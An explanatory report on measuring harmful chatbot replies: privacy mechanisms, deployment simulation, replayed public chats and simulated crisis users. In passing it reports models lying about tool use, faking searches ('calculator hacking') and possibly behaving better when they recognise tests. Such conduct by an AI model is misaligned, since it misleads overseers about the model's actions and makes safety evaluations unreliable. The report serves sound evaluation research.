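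How concentrated harm appears therefore depends on what counts as the same prompt. If each revision counts separately, the harm from one frequently edited request is spread over dozens of prompts, each sent only once, which is too few times to estimate a rate. Grouping the revisions provides repeated counts, but a small edit can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. Deshmukh and colleagues classified 43.5% of the story requests as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole, and a group of near-copies may contain both explicit and non-explicit requests.

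## How privacy protection limits what can be recovered

Dividing a harm report into smaller groups makes it easier to identify both the prompts responsible and the people who sent them. Reporting only combined counts doesn't prevent this, so developers also withhold small groups, draw a new sample for each study or add random noise to the counts. Some of these protections bias an analyst's estimates, while others only make them less precise.

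### Subtraction and reconstruction

In an example from Anthropic, its tool reports that 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations show "low" frustration and 29% show "medium". The tool withholds the last category because it is too small, but readers can work out that the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm in itself, because the inference doesn't show whose conversation it was.

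Overlapping totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose the tutoring company learns that 41 of last month's conversations were harmful, and that 40 of them came from users under 60. If the company has only one user aged 60 or over, it knows that this person had a harmful conversation, even though each total covers hundreds of people.

An attacker who gets enough overlapping totals can recover almost every individual entry if the errors in those totals are small. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, considered a database of n yes-or-no entries in which an attacker picks groups of entries and receives an approximate count of the yeses in each. They proved that if the errors are always well below √n, the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database in a feasible computing time. For 10,000 conversations, √n is 100, so errors of two or three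 in each count would give no protection against an attacker who could request enough counts.

Reconstructing nearly everything reveals less when harm is rare. If ten conversations in 10,000 are harmful, labeling all 10,000 harmless is already 99.9% correct. But exact counts would let an attacker find those ten by repeated halving. The attacker asks how many harmful conversations are in the first half, picks a half that contains at least one, and splits it again. This isolates one harmful conversation after at most 14 counts, so finding all ten takes at most 140.

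An analyst with a query service can choose the groups, unlike readers of a published report, but published tables can be risky too. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, the US Census Bureau decided to use differential privacy for its 2020 statistics after its own scientists ran an attack.

### Suppression thresholds and fresh samples

A suppression threshold is the minimum size a group must reach before a developer publishes results about it. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use published only results that covered at least 100 users, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026). A threshold should count people rather than conversations, because 50 conversations could all come from one person. The people must also be real, because fabricated inputs can make a group look larger than it is, according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*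 (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025).

Minimum-count thresholds can hide rare harms. Anthropic's outside partners each received results from about 250,000 conversations. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample that size contains about 25 harmful conversations, so a threshold of 50 would hide the whole category. If those harms were split equally among five types, the developer would need about 2.5 million conversations to publish each type separately, and more to allow for chance.

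Suppression also biases averages. Suppose a product has an average of four harmful conversations a week, and the developer publishes only weekly counts of five or more. The developer would publish counts for about 37% of weeks, and those counts would average 6.1. A reader who ignored the missing weeks would overestimate the average by about 50%. A reader who knew the rule could calculate the average with every missing week set to 0, then with every missing week set to 4, which would put the true average between about 2.3 and 4.8.

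Anthropic also draws a new random sample from a different period for each study. Someone in one study is probably not in the next, so subtracting one total from another doesn't isolate anyone. If two samples each have about 25 harmful conversations, chance alone makes the difference between the two counts vary by about seven.

The drawback is that results from different studies no longer describe the same traffic, so an analyst can't safely combine the harm count from one with the composition from another. No one can follow the same users across studies to see whether harm recurs, either. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research over time.

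### Differential privacy

Thresholds and fresh samples make attacks harder but don't set a limit on what an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does. Let M be the procedure that turns data into published results, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. For every such pair and every set S of possible results, the definition requires:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

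The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, including a particular conversation in the data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The second number, δ, allows a small probability of exceeding the limit and is often zero.

A developer can protect a count by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of adding z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). This is enough if one record changes the count by at most one. The typical size of the noise does not depend on the count.

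| True count | ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise relative to the count | Range of at least 95% of published values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 27% | 2 to 8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 14 | 283% | −25 to 35 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.03% | 4,997 to 5,003 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.3% | 4,970 to 5,030 |

Privacy noise barely affects a count of 5,000, even at ε = 0.1. Rare-event counts of that size already vary by about 71 through chance, and the noise raises this only to about 72. For a count of 5, the same noise raises the variation from about 2 to 14.

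The noise averages zero and developers can safely disclose its size, so an analyst can allow for it more easily than for suppression. This advantage disappears if the developer cleans up the noisy counts before publishing them. At ε = 0.1, adding noise to a true count of 5 gives zero or less about 32% of the time. If the developer replaces negative values with zero, the average published value rises from 5 to about 8.

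This noise affects small random batches most, and those were the most informative kind for learning from label proportions. In the dieting example, an analyst needed about 7,400 random batches of 100 conversations to detect the more dangerous prompt type. With noise at ε = 1 on every count, the analyst would need about 700,000. For the two batches of a million conversations with different shares of dieting questions, the same noise raises the standard error of the gap only from 17.3 to 17.4.

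Repeated publication uses up the privacy budget. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that two analyses of the same data, each with budget ε, have a combined budget of 2ε. A year of weekly counts at ε = 0.1 could use a budget of 5.2 for a person who appears in all of them. But if each conversation belongs to only one prompt type, publishing counts for twenty types uses no more budget than publishing a count for one. A second table that splits the same conversations by country would use more.

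### Google's two systems

Google has built two systems that produce differentially private statistics on how people use its AI tools. The first analyses data from phones, and *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it. Those programs run inside secure hardware that Google's staff can't inspect. A small language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and another program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise to the totals. Only the noisy totals leave the hardware, with ε = 1 in the published example.

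The system adds the noise after the model has answered, so the guarantee holds for any question an analyst asks, even one designed to single out a person. Outsiders can check the published code. But Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet protect against indirect leaks, such as through the timing of computations. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee user-level, but Cheu and colleagues specify that it covers a single upload from a device, so a person whose phone uploads several times has weaker protection.

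The system limits how much each upload can contribute to a total, to keep the noise small. It sets this limit automatically, aiming for the 83rd percentile of contributions in a sample of the data. A similar limit on users would partly hide how concentrated harm is among a few of them, which an analyst of harm wants to find. In the study of Grok's sexualised images, counting at most two cases per user would reduce the total from 1,526 to 1,009 and make the nine most active users indistinguishable from anyone else with more than one case.

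The second system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), groups chatbot conversations by subject, much as Anthropic's tool does. It first finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations. The privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for people who have many.

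The descriptions became much less complete as privacy increased. At the loosest setting tested, Urania covered 72% of the topics found by a version without privacy protection. At the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, which allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. At the loosest, the total ε was about 17 and the factor was 24 million. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, so a harm analyst couldn't assume that the dangerous ones were still covered.

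More data can make stricter privacy protection practical. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 for each conversation. They published the shares of conversations with certain features in about 800 clusters, after dropping clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They say the noise prevented precise comparisons of linguistic measures such as word counts.

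Those features were far more common than harm. In an average cluster of about 2,600 conversations, a feature present in 28% of them would appear about 700 times, while a harm with a rate of 0.05% would appear about once.

Privacy-protected statistics can also leave out the link between harm and topic. *SHIP* (2026) notes that most private methods for discovering categories publish a separate set of counts for each attribute. A reader would then have to use ecological inference again, with noisier totals. A developer that wants readers to know harm rates by topic has to count the combinations of harm and topic before adding noise.

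### Tests of what leaks

Before releasing its partners' data in August 2026, Anthropic gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in credits for using Claude. They could not identify any user or find a violation of Anthropic's threat model, its written account of which attacks the system should withstand. But they found one pattern the threat model didn't cover. A cluster description can repeat distinctive phrases from a widely used software tool, which let them link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will also make rare harms harder to see.

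The audit tested what a reader could learn from published results. Annamalai and colleagues used their own copy of the tool and invented medical conversations to show that layers of informal protection can fail against someone who can add conversations to the data. They dispute that the audit rules this out. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. In Annamalai and colleagues' tests, differential privacy protected the conversations better than a language model checking the output for leaks, though not reliably at very weak settings.

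Knop and Liu also report a test of whether an attacker could tell if a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without privacy protection; guessing gives 0.50. The attack barely worked even without protection, so this comparison is weak evidence for Urania's advantage.

Quoting users is much riskier than describing them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted identifiable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. None of the planted strings leaked once Mehta withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that matched patterns such as email addresses.

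The perfect result partly reflects the test's design, because the removal program also looked for strings like the planted ones. The test didn't check for paraphrased details or measure the two protections separately. Still, it shows that a threshold can remove many small topics while keeping most of the conversations. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but the remaining clusters still contained 93% of the planted strings.

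For harm counts, the most relevant tests measure what a batch total reveals about individual labels. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) measures how much more often an attacker guesses a label correctly after seeing the total. The attacker is assumed to see every case in a random batch and to know how labels relate to features. If features reveal nothing about labels and a share p of labels is positive, the improvement is at most √(p(1 − p)/k) in batches of k. With half the labels positive and batches of 100, the limit is five percentage points.

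This average can miss serious leaks when harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and a batch of 100 has a count of one. If the prompts all look equally risky, the chance that any given conversation was harmful rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The attacker's best guess for each is still "harmless", so the measured improvement is practically zero. If the prompts differ in risk, suspicion can fall on one person. If one prompt has a harm rate of 5% and the other 99 have a rate of 0.05%, a count of one means there is about a 52% chance that the first prompt produced the harmful conversation. A better predictor of η(x) therefore lets an attacker learn more from the same count.

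Busa-Fekete and colleagues also use a measure of relative change that captures such cases. By that measure, the leak from batch totals can be unbounded, because a count of zero proves that every case in the batch is negative. That is mostly harmless when the negative label means "nothing went wrong", but if every conversation in a batch were harmful, the total would expose everyone in it.

Randomised response is a differentially private method that flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before releasing it. In a comparison with totals, predictors trained on the flipped labels were generally at least as accurate for a given amount of leakage. Rare harms are harder to measure this way because at ε = 1 the method flips 27% of labels, so nearly all the "harmful" labels are false. Measuring a harm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value would take about 92 million flipped labels, whereas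 one noisy total over about 100,000 conversations would be enough.

### Where a prompt type becomes a person

A harm rate for all health questions can describe millions of people without exposing any of them. Anthropic's threat model allows such findings, even unflattering ones. The aim is to prevent readers from linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about such a person or about a small group, or discovering an organisation's private activities. Differential privacy similarly preserves large counts and obscures small ones. It can't stop people from applying a general finding to someone they know. If a report shows that a certain request often comes before self-harm, a parent who sees that request on a child's screen will draw a conclusion about the child, whether or not the child's conversation was in the data.

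When a prompt type has few users, naming it can identify individual conversations. In the example of ten prompts that always fail, each prompt appears once, so naming the prompts also identifies the harmful conversations. The jailbreak that 56 WildChat users sent would meet a minimum of 50 users but not one of 100. No single threshold suits every subject. Anthropic points out that narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming is much less serious than narrowing it to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship.

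Anthropic shared most of its partners' results about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Those descriptions could help other users do the same, but an outside analyst would need them to identify the prompts responsible.

Releasing conversations with the names removed would make inference from totals unnecessary, but it would expose users' personal traits through what they wrote. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in four countries. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender or similar traits, then asked a language model to guess these traits from the remaining messages. The model scored 0.86 out of 1 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It also misidentified half the women as men, so a release could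 expose some users and lead to false descriptions of others.

A business customer's logs link each prompt to an account, so if the tutoring company receives a harm count for a class of 12 students, or trains a predictor on small batches, it may learn which student had the harmful conversation. The developer could provide noisy counts for prompt types with thousands of conversations, which would still show the company where to improve its product. The developer's own analyst can also use such counts within a privacy budget, preferably from a few large batches that differ in composition. The public can correct for noise and suppression only if the developer publishes its rules for adding noise and suppressing counts. An auditor who writes the test prompts avoids the privacy problem because the results contain no users' conversations.

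## Measuring harm rates by running the model on known prompts

An auditor who can query a model can estimate a prompt's harm rate without a total harm count by sending the prompt many times and grading the replies. Sending it more times makes the estimate more precise, but relating the estimate to that total still requires knowing how often real users send similar prompts.

### Repeated sampling

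If an auditor sends prompt x to a model n times, each time in a new conversation, and H of the replies are harmful, the estimate of η(x) is H/n. Its standard error is:

√(η(x)(1 − η(x)) / n)

For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, 900 replies give a standard error of one percentage point. As with harm counts, rarer failures take more data. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 100,000 replies. These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes. When a harm is rare, a grader's false flags can outnumber the real cases, just as a classifier's can.

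If the harm rate for prompt x is η(x), the chance that all n replies are harmless is (1 − η(x))ⁿ, or about e^(−nη(x)). This falls to 5% when nη(x) is about 3, so an auditor who sees no harmful replies can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 replies, that bound is 0.3%. If users send the prompt 100,000 times a month, they could still get up to about 300 harmful replies.

An auditor has to send a prompt many times to learn whether that particular prompt is dangerous, but can estimate the average harm rate for a prompt type more precisely by sending many different prompts once each. Suppose the harm rates of health questions average 1%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the auditor sends 100 randomly chosen questions 100 times each, the standard error of the estimated average is about 0.3 points. If the auditor sends 10,000 different randomly chosen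 questions once each, the standard error is about 0.1 points.

The test also has to match the conditions that users face. Auditors usually query a model through its API, which lets programs send it prompts directly, and they may not see the instructions that an app adds to each user's message. The model behind the API can also change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that GPT-5's behaviour through the same API reversed completely in two months. A harm rate measured before such a change could be useless afterwards.

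### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can draw test prompts from its own traffic, so that each prompt type appears about as often as it does in real use. OpenAI does this to forecast how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation.

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model. Software removes account identifiers and identifying details. The researchers pick user messages at random and keep each one with everything that came before it. They delete the current model's answer and everything after it, and the new model writes an answer instead.

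An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Once the categories are final, the researchers freeze the grading instructions, and GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, labels each answer. The share of answers in each category is the forecast for that category. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

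Apart from chance and grading errors, the forecast for a category is:

Σ p_old(x) η_new(x)

Here p_old(x) is prompt x's share of the old model's traffic, and η_new(x) is the rate at which the new model misbehaves on x in the simulation. The forecast will be wrong if users start sending different prompts, or if the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, and about 200,000 from each of the three models before it. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to products that other companies build on OpenAI models.

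OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 was already in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. Forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a large change would be an increase or a decrease. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, or 92%. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven right. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where the scores couldn't show any change because the models never failed the test. When the researchers included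 all the categories they tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says the largest errors were roughly tenfold, though the largest in the paper's final figures is 21-fold. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

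| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

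The forecasts correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools but missed a rise of about two and a half times in emotional reliance. The 92% figure excludes that miss because OpenAI's usual test had no emotional reliance score for comparison. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

These are also absolute rates of bad replies in real traffic, which OpenAI left out of its October 2025 release on mental health. In this part of ChatGPT's traffic, about one GPT-5.4 reply in 27,000 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, by the grader's standard.

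On average, the simulation scored no better than a much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This advantage is useful for spotting problems, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

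Williams and colleagues found the main source of error by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own traffic. Because the model and prompts were the same, the simulated rates should have matched the real ones. For some categories they were far off, so the simulation must have differed from the product. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which they have since changed. Replacing GPT-5.4's prompts with GPT-5.2's made less difference. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been only about 2.5-fold.

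In the production data, the misbehaviour rate in a typical category varied more during one model's time in service than it did between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. But an analyst who infers rates from weekly totals and assumes they stay constant between model releases would probably be wrong for many categories.

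### Rare failures and models that recognise tests

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a failure at that rate would appear once on average and could easily not appear. By the 3/n rule, the rate would have to be about one in 67,000 for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. A failure that happens once in ten million replies would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

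Estimates of rates somewhat above the floor are still imprecise. With 200,000 replies, a forecast self-harm rate of 5.5 per 100,000 would be based on about 11 cases, so chance alone would give it a standard error of about 30%.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of the riskiest prompts and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a screening program picks out the 1% of prompts it rates riskiest. The developer could replay all of these and one in 100 of the rest, or about 2% of all prompts, and then count each failure among the rest 100 times. With a poor screener, the estimate would still be right on average, but it would be noisier because more of the failures would count 100 times.

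Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that someone is testing it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% to 100% of conventional tests. This matters for any auditor who writes prompts, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded for this reason that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, were weak evidence.

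AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When the second model had access to the original files and records of past responses, a model trying to tell the imitation from the real version did no better than chance.

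### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers, who can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, can replay public ones from WildChat instead. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tested how well this works. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and they compared the results with rates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

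Ninety-five percent of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold when they replayed recent production data. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, an outsider can still use WildChat to separate common failures from rare ones. WildChat is less useful for choosing between models. Its estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

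The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages. In 3%, the user only says hello. Sheahan and Carroll found that the estimates for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories.

The sample size also limits the estimates. With 100,000 replies, a failure must occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. GPT-5.4's real rate of unsafe help with self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000, so a sample of this size would contain about four cases on average, and anything from one to eight would be unremarkable.

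An outsider would probably do worse than OpenAI's researchers, who ran the models with the same safeguards as the real product and could read the models' private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers could also check their estimates against the real rates. Without those rates, an outsider wouldn't know whether a particular estimate was off by a factor of two or ten.

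Sheahan and Carroll also ran a comparison that outsiders could repeat. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. One explanation they offer is that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts. With 10,000 prompts, the 3/n limit is 30 per 100,000, so a model could have several times GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe self-harm replies and still produce none in the test.

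A business customer's own conversations are a better source of prompts than WildChat. Before switching to a new model, the tutoring company could replay a month of its conversations, about 83,000, using its own instructions and definition of harm. If it found no harmful replies, it could be 95% confident that the harm rate on those prompts was below about 3.6 per 100,000.

### Transluce's simulated users

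Random samples of messages contain few from people in crisis. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, so a sample of 100,000 would include about ten. Evaluators who want to study such conversations often simulate them.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of this kind in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Automated judges checked more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts.

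The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they still helped with stories about suicide or farewell notes when details suggested the user was in danger.

If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each model variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. The upper limit on a behaviour's rate is about 0.5% if it never appeared in 650 conversations, but 53% if it never appeared in four conversations with the same user. The data are therefore much better for comparing models than for finding which kind of user gets the worst replies from a particular model.

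OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the companies scanned user chats from a set period and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce has released MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

Usage data could also help turn test results into estimates for real traffic. Many of Transluce's simulated users are deliberately difficult cases, so a rate of 36% among them doesn't mean 36% of real users in crisis get such replies. Suppose a model reinforces delusions in 60% of conversations with one kind of user and 10% with another. If a test has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35%. If the first kind makes up 5% of real users in crisis and the second kind makes up the rest, the real rate is 12.5%.

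### Checking direct rates against a published total

An auditor who has measured a harm rate for each prompt type can check whether the rates, weighted by each type's share of traffic, add up to the developer's total.

Suppose a developer reports 250 harmful conversations in a million, along with the share of each prompt type. The auditor's tests give these rates:

| Prompt type | Share of traffic | Harmful per 10,000 | Expected in a million |
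|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Health questions | 10% | 4 | 40 |
| Everything else | 80% | 0.5 | 40 |

The expected counts add up to 180, which leaves 70 harmful conversations unexplained. The auditor may have missed a dangerous prompt type. Role-play, for example, would account for the gap if it made up 2% of traffic, had a harm rate of 35.5 per 10,000 and was absent from the tests of "everything else". The traffic shares could also be wrong, and the gap would disappear if personal advice made up about 17% of traffic instead of 10%. The developer may also grade differently from the auditor. A classifier with a specificity of 99.993% would produce about 70 false flags in a million conversations.

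The auditor and the developer could test the last explanation by grading the same replies. Comparing several batches would help tell the others apart. False flags leave a similar gap in every batch of the same size, while a missing prompt type makes the gap grow and shrink with that type's share of the batch.

Such a check takes a lot of test replies. With 100,000, divided most efficiently among the three types, the predicted total would have a standard error of about 34. The published count also varies by chance, so a gap of 70 between the predicted and published counts would be less than two standard errors. With a million replies, the same gap would be nearly four. More than half of the replies should go to "everything else", even though it is the safest type, because a small error in its rate affects 80% of the traffic.

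The rates can be wrong even if the sum matches the total, because errors can cancel. An auditor who tests harder health questions than real users ask will overestimate the harm rate for health questions, and this could hide a missing prompt type. Williams and colleagues warn that the two kinds of error in their forecasts can also offset each other.

The public can attempt a very rough check of the harm rate for delusions. If 10 messages in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a model reinforces delusions in 2% to 36% of such cases, it should give between 0.2 and 3.6 harmful replies per 100,000. GPT-5.4's measured rate was 5.2. But OpenAI rounded its estimate of 10 messages, and the unrounded figure could have been almost 15, which alone would raise the upper figure to about 5.4. The three numbers also come from different periods and graders, and Transluce counted conversations while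 OpenAI counted messages and replies. A useful check would need figures for the same model, traffic and definition of harm.

### Long conversations, app safeguards and later harm

Deployment simulation replaces only one reply, so the earlier turns still come from the old model. If the old model encouraged a delusion for 39 replies, the new one continues from there, even if it would have challenged the delusion at the start. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. But a model's behaviour can change over a conversation. In the 20-turn scenarios of *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but only GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on.

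A rate per reply also doesn't determine the rate per conversation. If each reply independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. If harmful replies tended to occur in the same conversations, fewer conversations would be affected, but each affected conversation would contain more harmful replies.

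Consumer apps may have safeguards that the API lacks, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out, so API tests could overstate the harm that app users face. Transluce, which had special access to compare the two, found that the apps weren't generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help. It could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the API, because the developers had removed them from their apps. The app's safeguards don't matter for the tutoring company, because it uses the API.

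These tests all measure what the model writes, but some harm happens after the chat ends. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems. A grader can't see such outcomes, and the same reply may be harmless to a novelist but dangerous to someone planning suicide. Half of Transluce's 14 behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory and include help with creative writing about suicide. An auditor can measure how often a model gives that help, but would need information from outside the conversation to estimate how often it leads to injury or death.

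## What a safety report would need to contain

A developer could publish enough for outsiders to estimate the harm rates of broad prompt types without releasing any conversations. Some of this information would take almost no work to add to a safety report, but some would require someone to read private conversations, or would show people who want to misuse a model where its safeguards are weakest.

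### Denominators and tables

A harm count can rise because replies became more dangerous, because more people used the chatbot, or because the company caught more cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that any monitoring system has to separate these causes, which requires measuring exposure as well as counting harms.

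Self-driving cars show how this can work. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven, so anyone can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these records with a database built from news stories. The database held only 75 incidents from more than ten years, and its reports lagged by an average of 170 days.

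For a chatbot, the denominator should cover the same dates and use the same unit as the count, so a count of affected users needs the total number of users. Publishing the denominator poses almost no privacy risk, but competitors may learn from it how much traffic the company has. A company that wants to hide its total traffic can publish a rate from a random sample along with the sample's size, as Anthropic did in its disempowerment study.

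With a table of harmful and total conversations for each prompt type, readers could calculate each type's harm rate without inferring it from aggregate counts. In the two-week example, estimating the rate for personal advice from weekly totals takes about ten times as much traffic as counting the harmful advice conversations directly. However, rare types may fall below the suppression threshold, and attackers would learn what to try from a high failure rate for a narrow type, such as questions about one kind of weapon. A developer could publish the counts for broad types and give those for dangerous narrow types only to a regulator.

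A developer that won't publish harm by prompt type could still publish harm counts and compositions for several groupings of the same traffic. The groups have to differ enough in composition to satisfy the rank condition. A single table with a cell for each combination of week and country is more informative than separate totals by week and by country, and it uses less of a differential privacy budget, but noise and suppression affect its smaller cells more.

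To show whether a few people account for most of the harm, the report would need to count users by how many harmful conversations each had. Broad categories protect users' privacy but can hide the concentration. In the study of Grok's sexualised images, a single row for "two or more" would have hidden the nine people responsible for a fifth of the cases. A large chatbot's report could also give the share of harm from the most active 1% of affected users. Among weekly ChatGPT users flagged for psychosis or mania, that 1% would still be about 5,600 people. The main privacy risk is inside the company, which has to keep harm labels linked to accounts for as long as it keeps counting.

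### Errors, definitions and model changes

Error rates would let readers correct a published share. If OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is uncorrected, a precision of 60% and a recall of 90% would give a corrected estimate of 0.047%. Measuring precision takes reviewers' time, and measuring recall takes much more. Publishing recall by topic would also show attackers which requests tend to escape detection. This risk matters more for weapons than for mental health, where most users probably aren't trying to evade a classifier.

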